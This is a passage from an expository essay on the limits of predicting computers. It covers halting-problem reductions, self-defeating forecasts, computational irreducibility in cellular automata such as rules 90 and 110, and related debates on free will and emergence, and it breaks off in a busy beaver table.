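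The proof shows that a method for answering any of these questions would also solve the halting problem. Suppose we had a method for recognising programs that square their input. For any program p and input x, we can write a program Q that receives a number n, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then returns n². If p stops on x, Q returns the square of every number it receives. If p runs for ever on x, Q never returns anything, so it is not a squaring program. Applying the method to Q would therefore determine whether p stops on x, and no method can do that for every p and x.

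Therefore, no single procedure can determine, for all programs, whether two versions of a program always give the same results or whether a program's output can ever contain a certain password. Individual programs may still be easy to predict. Anyone can see that a program with the single instruction "multiply the input by itself and return the result" returns squares.

### Why the proofs need unlimited memory

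Both theorems are about machines that never run out of memory. The program that searches for Fermat's numbers needs such a machine, since the numbers it tries keep growing. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of states. If it receives no input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will repeat the same loop for ever. A machine with n bits has at most 2^n states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2^n steps, it never will.

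The seven-cell row of rule 110 has 128 possible states, so it has to repeat one within 128 steps. Continuing the earlier calculation by hand shows that it does so much sooner:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 8 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 9 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

From step 7 onwards, the row alternates between these two states. Anyone who has worked this out can write down the row at step 1,000,001 without calculating the steps in between.

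So the halting problem has a general solution for machines with limited memory, although it might require watching the Manchester computer for about 2^165,000 steps. The reversal still limits how small a checker can be. If a checker for all machines of a certain size could fit inside a machine of that size, with enough room left for the reversal and the text it has to examine, the checker would be wrong about that machine. A checker that is always right therefore needs more memory than the machines it checks.

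### A device that reads its own forecast

Unlike D, which computes the result it reverses, a simpler device can reverse a forecast that someone gives it. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a box with a red light and a green light. Entering the forecast "red" turns on the green light, and entering "green" turns on the red light. Dorst notes that the halting proof has the same structure.

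This box is even simpler than Turing's wheel. Its specification takes two lines, and anyone can understand why it behaves as it does. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that the box is easy to predict when somebody else supplies the forecast. Only forecasters who must feed in their own forecast have difficulty. Prediction can therefore fail even when nothing about a machine is hidden or hard to understand.

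Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put the problem into a few equations. At time t1 a forecaster has to write down P, which is either 0 or 1. At a later time t2 the device performs an act A, which is also 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if

P = A

But the device receives the forecast and does the opposite, so

A = not-P

A correct forecast would therefore require

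P = not-P

which has no solution. In arithmetic, not-P is 1 − P, and P = 1 − P would make P one half, which is not an allowed forecast.

Rummens and Cuypers give the forecaster unlimited information and computing power, but this doesn't change the equation. The outcome is still determined. They suppose that a forecaster who finds no solution writes 0 by default. The device then does 1, and everyone, including the forecaster, can know this in advance. But the forecaster can't use this knowledge to write a correct prediction, because writing 1 would make the device do 0.

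A separate observer, whose forecast P* never reaches the device, can work out that the forecaster will write 0 and the device will do 1, and so correctly gives P* = 1. The forecaster is an embedded predictor, which is in the same world as the thing it predicts and can affect it by making a forecast. The observer is an external predictor, whose forecast has no effect on the thing predicted. The laws and starting conditions fix both P and A. The observer can set P* equal to A, but the forecaster is correct only if P itself equals A, which nothing guarantees.

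Rummens and Cuypers placed their external predictor outside the universe. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) later conceded that this idea is not very well defined, since it is unclear what powers such a being has, and that there is probably good reason to drop it. Someone predicting a computer doesn't need to be outside the universe. A person who writes a forecast on paper and leaves it in a drawer is external in the relevant sense, because the computer never receives the forecast.

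A forecast does not have to fail just because the device reads it. There are only four ways for a device with two possible acts to react to a forecast:

| Reaction of the device | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Does 0 whatever the forecast | 0 |
| Does 1 whatever the forecast | 1 |
| Does the same as the forecast | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite of the forecast | None |

Rummens and Cuypers call the obliging device in the third row an exception, and expect that forecasts which influence their own outcome will generally have no correct value. That seems too pessimistic. Where a forecast can take intermediate values, a correct one often exists. Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast of x per cent for a candidate, some supporters stay at home, and the candidate gets 60 − 0.2x per cent. A forecast of 60 would lead to a result of 48. But the pollster can solve

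x = 60 − 0.2x

publish a forecast of 50, and be right. A solution like this exists whenever the result, which must lie between 0 and 100, changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The box with two lights has no such solution because it can only jump from one light to the other.

### From Popper to Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits prediction. Rummens and Cuypers count three arguments in his paper. Two amount to the claim that a physical predictor can't completely describe its own activity or hold enough information about itself. This claim has some merit, since a machine with n bits of memory generally can't store a separate copy of all n bits and still have room to work on it. But this limits only that machine, and a larger one could make the prediction.

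Popper's other argument used Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of mathematical proof. Popper suggested that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

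The impossibility of self-prediction does not imply that the universe as a whole is indeterministic, though Popper took it to suggest this, according to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. The box with two lights has exactly one possible next state for each forecast it receives, however often the forecasts are wrong.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, considered forecasts shown to the person they are about. In a 1967 lecture, which Takács recounts, he imagined that the brain works as mechanically as a clock, and that a computer could collect all the relevant facts about someone's brain without disturbing it and predict what it will do. If the person then sees the forecast, their brain changes because it now contains new information, but the computer calculated the forecast for a brain without that information. The same goes for a digital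 machine, since typing a forecast into it changes its memory.

MacKay was right that anyone who intends to reveal a forecast has to account for the effect of revealing it. But hearing a forecast can change a person's state without changing their decision. People who hear that they will eat breakfast tomorrow usually still eat it. The forecast fails only if the person actually contradicts it, which Takács overlooks when she imagines a man called Peter reading a computer's prediction of his own decision on a monitor. She concludes that he can never calculate his decision in advance, because he can always contradict the result.

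MacKay also held that a forecast of someone's choice is true only if it would still hold after the person had seen and believed it. By that standard, many statements about future choices are neither true nor false. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth highly implausible, and their example supports them. The external observer forecast that the device would do 1. The forecast would have failed if the device had received it, but the device did not receive it, and the forecast came true.

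Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) gave the argument another form. As Rummens and Cuypers describe it, the person or machine has the same information and predictive ability as the forecaster, and so can work out the forecast without being told it and do the opposite. This is closer to the halting proof, since D also contains its own copy of the predictor.

Scriven concluded that the forecaster's information either implies the wrong choice or implies none at all. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused what the information implies with what an embedded forecaster can deduce from it and write down. In their default case, the information implies that the device will do 1. An external observer can derive this, but the embedded forecaster cannot write it down and be right.

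### Whether computing speed matters

Lewis and Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They took him to be claiming an unpredictability that does not depend on limits to the forecaster's data or calculating power. According to Rummens and Cuypers, they attributed the paradox to the speeds at which the two sides can calculate.

A good reply to Scriven's version is that a forecaster with more computing time than the device can predict what it will do. Suppose the device has time for a million steps before it must act, and works by running a copy of the forecaster's method and reversing the result. If the method takes 900,000 steps, the device finishes in time and the forecast fails. If the method takes two million steps, the device runs out of time and does whatever its program specifies for that case. A forecaster with time for two million steps can simulate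 all million of the device's steps and correctly forecast what it will do.

Rummens and Cuypers describe the process as a series of secret forecasts, each of which gives the device a new result to reverse. They consider three possibilities:

| Speed of the two sides | Outcome according to Rummens and Cuypers |
|---|---|
| Both finite | It depends on the machines, but for any forecaster one can imagine a faster device |
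| Both infinite | The forecast switches between 0 and 1 without end, and the equation still has no solution |
| Forecaster infinite, device finite | The forecaster succeeds, but with a very fast device only by waiting until it no longer has time to react |

They object that waiting until the last instant is hardly prediction, so in their version the forecaster must write down the forecast at a fixed time, a definite interval before the act.

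Rummens and Cuypers's answer works for a device that receives the forecast, because the device only has to read one digit and reverse it, even if the forecaster spent a thousand years on the calculation. It doesn't work for Scriven's version, where the device has to repeat the forecaster's entire calculation and may not have enough time. So Lewis and Richardson's reply works against Scriven.

### Complete knowledge and the laws of nature

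Ismael argues that no predictor inside a deterministic universe could have the complete knowledge of the universe's state that Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, a list of objects and forces determines what happens next only if it is complete, because an unlisted object could exert another force. No amount of fact-collecting could establish that nothing was missing. Special relativity adds another obstacle, because nothing travels faster than light. A radio signal that is 200,000 kilometres away when the forecaster writes down the forecast can reach the device and affect it less than a second later, and no information about the signal could have reached the forecaster in time.

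Dorst objects that the forecaster might guess that the list is complete. If both the guess and the calculation are correct, the prediction should be too, but the device will still do the opposite. A lack of knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dorst also imagines a universe like the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, in which the edges are labelled. An inhabitant could explore every cell and work out the total state.

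For computers, Dorst's objection seems right. A computer with a well-defined boundary resembles the grid with labelled edges, because its design fixes the number of bits, so an engineer who has read them all knows that the list is complete. Ismael's point still applies to whatever crosses the boundary, such as key presses and cosmic rays.

Ismael offered a different explanation in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free*, and Dorst defends it. It depends on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens rather than rules that make things happen. The laws therefore summarise the device's act too. If the forecaster knew the starting conditions and calculated correctly, but the device did something else, then the forecaster was mistaken about the laws. Dorst compares such laws to a melody, which depends on all of its notes, including those still to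 come. Dorst accepts that the explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future.

This view may have merit in physics, but it can't explain why forecasts of a machine fail, because somebody wrote down the machine's rule before it ran and the forecaster can read it. In the default case, the forecaster can know the rule and the state, calculate correctly that the device will do 1, and still write 0, so the written forecast is wrong even though the forecaster is not mistaken about anything. Rummens describes the forecaster as having a correct prediction that it cannot reveal without making it false.

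### Whether the paradox is the halting problem again

According to Takács, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox comes from the halting problem itself, whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. If a machine in the universe can run the predictor's method, it can then do the opposite of what the method predicts, so even an outside predictor using that method will be wrong about it. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but calls its conditions rather artificial and denies that every case of the paradox works this way. In the default case, for example, anyone can work out what the forecaster and the device will do.

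Both arguments hold, but for different devices. The box with two lights can do the opposite of a forecast only if it receives that forecast. A machine with a copy of a forecasting method can do the opposite of what the method predicts even if nobody reveals the prediction, as long as the copy finishes in time. Another method may still predict that machine correctly.

Takács infers from Gijsbers's argument that no deterministic system can be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor. The halting proof doesn't support this. The wheel is deterministic, and one can predict it with a single division. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) defends the opposite position, that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is right about forecasts that never reach the device but too strong for revealed ones, because the equation P = not-P has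 no solution, however much the forecaster knows.

### When a forecast can reach a computer

A person who predicts a computer's behaviour is normally an external predictor. The machine follows the rule s_(t+1) = f(s_t, i_t), so a forecast can affect it only as part of its input i_t. If a programmer writes on a notepad that the program will print 7, the machine goes through the same states as it would have without the note.

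Even storing a correct forecast in the machine usually doesn't make the forecast false. If the programmer saves it in a file, the computer's complete state changes, but a program that never opens the file will print the same output. The paradox arises only if the program reads the forecast and does the opposite. A programmer can write such a program in a few lines of code, and every forecast she types in before it produces its result will then be wrong. She could still tell a colleague the correct result before each run, provided she had already decided what to type.

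A forecast can also affect a machine when people act on it. An operator who predicts that a server will run out of memory at noon may install more at eleven, so the server keeps running. Ismael gives the stock market as an example of the same effect among people, since traders act on one another's predictions. Published forecasts can likewise affect a trading program that reads them.

In the remaining case, the machine contains a working copy of the forecaster's method. If the forecaster follows a written procedure, a programmer can easily copy it into the machine. If the forecaster relies on judgement, the programmer would need a model of that person that can reproduce the forecast before the machine has to act.

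## Whether a prediction can be faster than the machine

If a forecast is kept from the machine, the machine can't read it and do the opposite. But the forecast is of little use unless it is ready before the machine reaches the predicted state, and that depends on how much calculation the forecast takes.

### What certainty costs for 300 bits

Because a machine with n bits and no input must stop or repeat a state within 2^n steps, a forecaster can in principle answer every question about its future. This takes little memory, since the forecaster can run two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine enters a loop, the two copies will eventually be in the same state, and the forecaster then knows that the machine will only repeat itself.

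Going through every possible state of even a small memory would take too long. Three hundred bits, about enough to store a phrase of 37 letters, have 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that went through a billion of them a second would need about 6 × 10^73 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

Most machines would repeat a state much sooner. A 300-bit machine with a randomly chosen successor for each state would typically do so after about 2 × 10^45 steps, which would still take 6 × 10^28 years at the same speed.

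A machine can have a very long loop and still be easy to predict. A 300-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step goes through all 2^300 states before it repeats one, but until then it holds the number t after t steps. Prediction takes an enormous amount of computation only when the forecaster has no better method than running the machine and the question is about its whole future. Finding the state after a million steps takes at most a million steps of simulation, however many bits the machine has.

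### Predicting in the worst case

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. They usually count a problem as tractable if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and they call the class of these problems P. For n = 300, n³ is only 27 million.

Deciding whether an n-bit machine will ever reach a given state is a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory of at most a fixed power of n, however long it takes. The computer can simulate the machine and count the steps, stopping if the count reaches 2^n. It needs about n bits for the machine's state and n for the count.

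The problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means that one can quickly rewrite any other problem in PSPACE as a question about whether some machine reaches some state. A fast general method for answering such questions would therefore also solve every other problem in PSPACE fast, including the problem of deciding who wins a game of Hex from a given position on a board of any size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

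For questions about a definite time, the best-known result is about rule 110. The value of a cell after t steps depends on a triangle of earlier cells, so simulation finds it with about t² updates, which puts the problem in P. A much faster method might use a huge number of processors at once and finish in far fewer than t rounds, perhaps in (log t)², which is about 400 when t is a million. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if parallel processors could speed it up that much, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, though again without proof.

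Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. His way of encoding a computation in the row could make the computation exponentially slower. Neary and Woods found an encoding that avoids this slowdown.

Both completeness results are about the worst case, so they don't establish that any particular starting row is hard. The hard rows are those that encode some other difficult computation, while a row of all 0s stays all 0s. Even if the unproved assumptions are true, P-completeness would allow a method that needs only t√t updates instead of t², a thousand times fewer when t is a million.

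### Wolfram's claim

In a 1985 article and his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram made the much bolder claim that most systems with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible. According to the book, predicting such a system means "going through as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system". The philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi, who quotes this passage in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), complains that Wolfram did not say precisely what he meant by this and gave no formal proof.

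He traces the claim to another of Wolfram's conjectures, that every process is universal unless it settles into a constant or repeating pattern. Researchers have proved universality for only a few cellular automata, including rule 110. Universality also wouldn't be enough to establish Wolfram's claim, since it rules out a single method that answers every question about a machine's whole future, but not shortcuts in particular cases.

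Wolfram also sorted the elementary rules into four classes by the patterns they produce: uniform, repeating, apparently random, and a mixture of order and disorder. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Wolfram held that the rules in the last two classes have no shortcuts. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of a rule with apparently random patterns, but rule 90 has an excellent shortcut, so looking random isn't enough to make a process irreducible.

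### The shortcut in rule 90

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This operation is called exclusive-or and written ⊕. If x_t(i) is the value of cell i at step t, then

x_1(i) = x_0(i − 1) ⊕ x_0(i + 1)

Applying the rule again gives

x_2(i) = x_1(i − 1) ⊕ x_1(i + 1) = x_0(i − 2) ⊕ x_0(i) ⊕ x_0(i) ⊕ x_0(i + 2)

The two middle terms cancel, because the exclusive-or of any value with itself is 0. What remains is

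x_2(i) = x_0(i − 2) ⊕ x_0(i + 2)

So two steps of rule 90 amount to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. By the same reasoning, four steps use neighbours four places away, eight steps use neighbours eight places away, and so on. After ten doublings,

x_1024(i) = x_0(i − 1024) ⊕ x_0(i + 1024)

A forecaster can work out the value of one cell at step 1,024 from just two cells in the first row. Simulating every cell that might affect it would take 1,024², or 1,048,576, updates.

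The doubling is visible when the row starts with a single 1. At steps 2 and 4, only two 1s are left, two and four places from the centre:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

For a number of steps that isn't a power of two, the forecaster combines several jumps. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, it reaches step 1,000 in six jumps.

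The method works because, under rule 90, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the result, whatever the other cells hold. Under rule 110, changing the left neighbour changes the result if the cell and its right neighbour are both 1, but not if the cell is 1 and its right neighbour is 0. The contributions of different cells therefore don't cancel as they do under rule 90.

Some rules have shortcuts that anyone can find by looking at a few rows. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of rule 158. Starting from a single 1, its row at any even step consists of the block 1110 over and over, with one more 1 at the end. To get the row at step 1,000, one writes the block 500 times and adds a 1. They classify the rules by how the work grows with the number of steps, n:

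| Rule, starting from a single 1 | What happens | Work to simulate n steps | Work to find row n directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The 1 stays where it is | Proportional to n | The same for every n |
| 2 | The 1 moves one place at each step | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| 90 and 158 | A regular pattern spreads | Proportional to n² | Proportional to n |
| 30 and 110 | A complicated pattern spreads | Proportional to n² | They found no direct method |

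### Steps and seconds

Irreducibility concerns the number of steps a prediction takes, not the number of seconds, so a faster copy of the machine can still predict a process that has no shortcut. But how far ahead the copy gets depends entirely on the hardware. A copy that runs a thousand times as fast takes a year to predict a thousand years ahead, whereas the rule 90 shortcut takes only one more doubling to get from step 1,024 to step 2,048.

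Even rule 110 can be predicted in fewer steps than it takes to run, so the claim that a prediction needs as many steps as the process itself is false if taken literally. A cell's value ten steps from now depends on the current values of 21 cells, which can form 2^21, or about 2.1 million, different patterns. A programmer can compute the result for each pattern once, store the results in a table, and then advance ten steps at a time with one look-up per cell.

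This speeds up the prediction by the same factor, however far ahead the forecaster looks. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that one can similarly speed up any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by any constant factor, apart from the time it needs to read its input. A sensible definition of irreducibility must therefore ignore constant factors and depend on whether the speed-up factor grows with the number of steps, as it does for rule 90.

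The number of steps a prediction takes also depends on the kind of machine that makes it. To check whether a text of n letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to keep going back and forth between the two ends, which takes about n² steps. A machine with two tapes needs only about n. A reduction from n² to n is the most that extra tapes can achieve, but it is as large as the saving for rule 90. Step counts can therefore be compared fairly only between machines of the same kind.

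### A definition that allows detours

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define Wolfram's idea precisely. They thought it too strict to call a process irreducible only if every way of reaching its nth state passes through all the earlier states. A program could simulate rule 110 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back in the final row. It may never produce any of the earlier rows, but it isn't a shortcut.

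They also rejected a definition based on the length of the shortest program that prints the row. Under that definition, a rule that only adds a 1 at each end of the row at every step would have counted as irreducible.

Their own definition allows for programs whose intermediate results can quickly be converted into the automaton's rows. Let E_n be the row after n steps, and call a program a simulator if it produces E_1, E_2, ..., E_n in order. Let T(n) be the time the most efficient simulator needs, so that it spends T(n)/n on each row on average. A program is an approximation of a simulator if it produces intermediate results r_1, r_2, ..., and a fixed second program can turn each r_i into E_i in a time that becomes negligible compared with that average. In the example with swapped digits, the second program swaps them back. The automaton is irreducible if every program that can find E_n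 for all n is an approximation of a simulator.

A limit on speed follows from this:

1. Take any program that finds E_n for every n. If the automaton is irreducible, the program must produce the intermediate results r_1, r_2 and so on.
2. Change the program so that it pauses at each of these results, converts it into the corresponding row, writes the row down and carries on. It is now a simulator.
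3. The n conversions together take a negligible time compared with T(n), so the changed program needs about as long as the original.
4. No simulator is faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor, so the original program can't be either.

The words "for all n" are essential because a program can store any single answer and print it. Finding the millionth row of rule 30 by simulation takes about a trillion updates, but a program that already contains the row only has to print its two million or so digits. Somebody has to find the row before they can write that program, but the program still exists and is faster than simulation. Therefore only the general task of finding the state at any requested step can be irreducible in this sense, not the task of finding one particular state.

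Zwirn and Delahaye also prove that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine by much across all programs. The proof uses functions that can be computed in slightly more than n² log n steps but not in n². A universal machine can run a program for such a function with a further slowdown of only log n, so it needs slightly more than n² (log n)² steps. If someone could speed up the universal machine by more than a factor of about (log n)² on every program, it would compute the function in n² steps, which is impossible. When n is one million, that factor is about 400. The theorem still allows enormous savings on individual programs. For example, if a program counts to a billion and then prints 7, someone can predict its output without doing the counting.

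In a later paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) made the definition more flexible. Suppose f is irreducible and g equals f at every odd position but is always 1 at even positions. Half of g's values are trivial to compute, but the rest are as hard as f's. He calls a function strongly irreducible if every value requires the long path, and irreducible if infinitely many do. He also had to assume that each function he considered has a most efficient program, which some artificial problems lack because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one.

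### No proven examples

As of 2023, nobody had proved that any function meets this definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes such a proof as currently out of reach. The usual examples, rules 30 and 110, are therefore only conjectured to be irreducible.

Several other candidates have not held up well. Zwirn and Delahaye's list in 2011 included 2^n written in decimal, the factorial n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n) and the nth prime number. But squaring 2 four times gives 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, which is 2^16, and skips most of the powers in between. Two years later, Zwirn noted that the same method works for powers of 3, and that the factors of n! can be multiplied in any order. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes up to a given limit without finding each one, so they can find the nth prime without listing all the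 earlier ones.

Zwirn's 2023 paper names another candidate, Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves one square forward. On an initially white grid, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, then it repeats a 104-step pattern for ever, moving away in a straight line. Zwirn is surely right that nobody would guess this from the rules. But the ant's behaviour on such a grid is not irreducible, because a forecaster can simulate the first 10,000 or so steps and then find its position after a trillion steps with a division by 104.

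People can also know every detail of a machine and still miss a shortcut. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a puzzle in which a computer squares a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Anyone who knows the two primes whose product is N can get the result with a short calculation. Without them, as far as anyone knows, the only way is to do all the squarings one after another. N is part of the machine's specification and determines the primes, but finding them may be hopeless. So the failure to find a shortcut for rule 30 doesn't prove that there isn't one, though many years of failure are some evidence.

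### Gorard's slowdown theorem

Another approach is to prove that irreducible systems exist without identifying one in nature. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, published in 2018 while he was working at Wolfram's company, Gorard imagines a computer inside a larger deterministic system. In his example, the computer's output sets the position of a cannon that fires a particle at a wedge, and the particle bounces up or down. Suppose some method could always work out the result in fewer steps than the system takes. The computer could use that method to predict the particle's direction, then aim the cannon to send the particle the other way. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method can exist.

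This argument is the reversal in the halting proof with a time limit added. Like that proof, it uses a machine built to defeat a general method, so it doesn't show that rule 30 or the weather is irreducible. Gorard's definition of reducibility is also too broad. He calls a computation reducible if some machine of the same kind gets the result for one fixed input in fewer steps. Almost every long calculation with a short answer meets that definition, because a machine with the answer stored in it can print it immediately.

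The argument does work against a single method meant to predict every machine of a certain kind. Krumm and Müller (2021) report in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that the physicist Seth Lloyd had given it in that form. Lloyd considered programs that must reach a decision within a time limit, and argued that any general method for working out their decisions must sometimes take longer than the programs do.

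Gorard concludes that the hypothesis that the universe is a computation has no predictive power, because no simulation could run faster than the universe itself. That doesn't follow, even if he is right about the universe as a whole. People predict eclipses centuries ahead, because the positions of the sun and moon don't depend on most of what happens in the universe.

### The cook and the safe

Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why people seem to have free will, even if definite laws govern their brains, since nobody can predict what they will do by a shorter computation. Bringsjord objected that seeming free doesn't make anyone free. Krumm and Müller take this objection seriously and propose a property related to irreducibility, computational sourcehood, that they think bears on actual freedom.

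Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John, who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, someone scanned his flat and his brain in perfect detail, gave the data to a powerful computer and locked the computer in a safe. The computer correctly works out that he will make the omelette, finishing before breakfast if it is fast and afterwards if it is slow. Krumm and Müller argue that its speed can't affect whether John chose freely. They think this depends on whether the computation had to include something corresponding to his thoughts about his wife. If it did, the simulation contained another version of John's deliberation, and one can still regard him as the source of his decision. If the computer got the answer by unrelated means, he has some reason to worry.

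They conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it has. They have not proved this, and it was difficult even to state precisely.

Some machines can be predicted faster than they run. Krumm and Müller describe a program that laboriously computes a huge prime number, discards it and stops without output. A universal machine with a special instruction to recognise this program can stop at once.

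It is also unclear when one machine contains a simulation of another. Suppose it does whenever a fast program can extract the second machine's states from the first. Then a clock that only counts steps would contain a simulation of every machine, because the extracting program could read the count and do the simulating itself. Conversely, they describe a universal machine that does simulate other machines step by step but encrypts nearly all of its working data, so no simple program could extract the states. Their latest proposal requires similar states of the simulated machine to correspond to similar states of the simulator, but they have not yet found a rigorous definition of "similar".

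The encrypted machine also bears on whether people can understand computers. Its forecasts would be perfect, and its memory would contain every step that led to them, but a person could read almost none of that memory.

### How exact a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi grants Wolfram his conjectures for the sake of argument and objects that they imply much less unpredictability than people think. He considers several things that irreducibility could mean and finds that each leaves a lot of room for prediction:

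| What irreducibility might mean | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No general method can determine whether the process ever stops | One method that is right for every input | Several methods that are each right for many inputs |
| No method's cost grows more slowly with the number of steps | A method whose advantage keeps growing | A faster method for a limited number of steps |
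| Exact prediction is NP-hard, like finding the shortest round trip through many towns | A fast exact method, as far as anyone knows | Good approximate answers |

He argues that scientists never require perfect predictions. They judge weather forecasts by how often they are right, how precise they are and how far ahead they reach, and a forecast of 14.5 degrees is good if the temperature turns out to be 14. Irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or are perfectly precise, so it is compatible with predictions good enough for any practical purpose. Researchers have also found that some apparently irreducible cellular automata become predictable under coarse-graining, which describes them in larger units and drops the finer detail.

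This is persuasive for the weather but less so for computers. People routinely predict computers exactly by simulating them, and many questions about programs have no approximate answer. An encryption key with one wrong digit out of 128, for example, will not decrypt the file. Cryptographers also design programs whose next output digit nobody can guess noticeably better than chance without knowing a secret number the program uses. Digital machines can therefore be unpredictable even when the prediction need not be exact. But the evidence for this is years of failed attempts to break particular programs, not a theorem about irreducibility, so Tabatabaei Ghomi's logical point holds.

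Irreducibility applies to the whole row and need not apply to the feature that a forecaster wants to know about. Even if rule 110 is irreducible, for example, the length of the pattern it grows from a single 1 can be predicted exactly for any number of steps. The neighbourhood 001 gives 1, so the left edge of the pattern advances by one cell at every step. The neighbourhood 100 gives 0, so the pattern never spreads to the right. The neighbourhoods 010 and 110 both give 1, so the last 1 on the right stays where it is. After a million steps, the pattern will therefore be exactly 1,000,001 cells long, with a 1 at each end.

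### Weak emergence

The objection matters most for the philosopher Mark Bedau's theory of weak emergence. He calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the behaviour of the parts only by simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω depends on how fast it swings, so one can calculate the position at any t directly. There seems to be no such formula for the ball in a pinball machine, and one has to follow it from one bounce to the next. Bedau appeals to irreducibility to explain why nobody will find a formula in the future either.

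Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If only perfect predictions count, then every natural phenomenon is emergent, because nobody can predict one perfectly. If good predictions are enough, then irreducibility no longer guarantees that a system is unpredictable.

Bedau's later formulation (2008) is that one can't derive emergent features accurately and completely without simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that this makes the idea of emergence trivial. It probably does for pinball machines, but a defender of Bedau can answer that it doesn't for digital ones. One can predict rule 90 accurately and completely without simulation, but perhaps not rule 30. The demand for perfect prediction may therefore distinguish some digital machines from others, even though it doesn't distinguish between natural phenomena. Bedau still lacks a proof that rule 30, or any other natural example,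 can't be predicted this way.

A defender can also say that emergence comes in degrees, as Bedau himself has suggested. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure it by how much simulation a feature requires, but conceded that the amount depends on how one describes the system and counts the steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes this as a sign that such measures are arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because although the exact number of steps is arbitrary, how fast it grows is much less so. Changing the number of tapes on a Turing machine can reduce n² steps to n, but not 2^n steps to n².

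In his 2023 paper, Zwirn defends emergence by dividing it into an objective part, irreducibility, which would be the same for every observer, and a subjective part, surprise, which depends on how many steps an observer can follow mentally. Beings who could follow thousands of steps would not find Langton's ant surprising, but some longer process would still surprise them. This seems right about surprise, although the ant also shows that behaviour can be surprising without being irreducible, since its eventual straight path surprises people even though there is a simple shortcut for predicting it.

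Zwirn is less convincing when he treats understanding as partly the ability to simulate a process mentally. He and Delahaye had gone further, suggesting that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, people could never understand consciousness. But the eight entries of rule 110 explain why its pattern grows only to the left, and changing the entry for 100 from 0 to 1 would make it grow to the right as well. A person can understand this without being able to say what the middle of the millionth row looks like.

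## Computer experiments on very small machines

Nobody has proved that any particular machine lacks a shortcut. But researchers can try to predict every machine of a given size and see which ones they fail to predict. This is practical only for machines whose rules fit on a few lines.

### The busy beaver problem

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it stops. Such a machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it reads one cell, writes a digit there, moves one cell to the left or right, and goes to a line of its instruction table. This machine has two lines:

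| Line | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Stop |

Radó's machines start on line A with a tape full of 0s. This one stops at its sixth step:

| Steps taken | Tape (four cells) | Cell it reads next | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 | Third | A |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 | Fourth | B |
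| 2 | 0 0 1 1 | Third | A |
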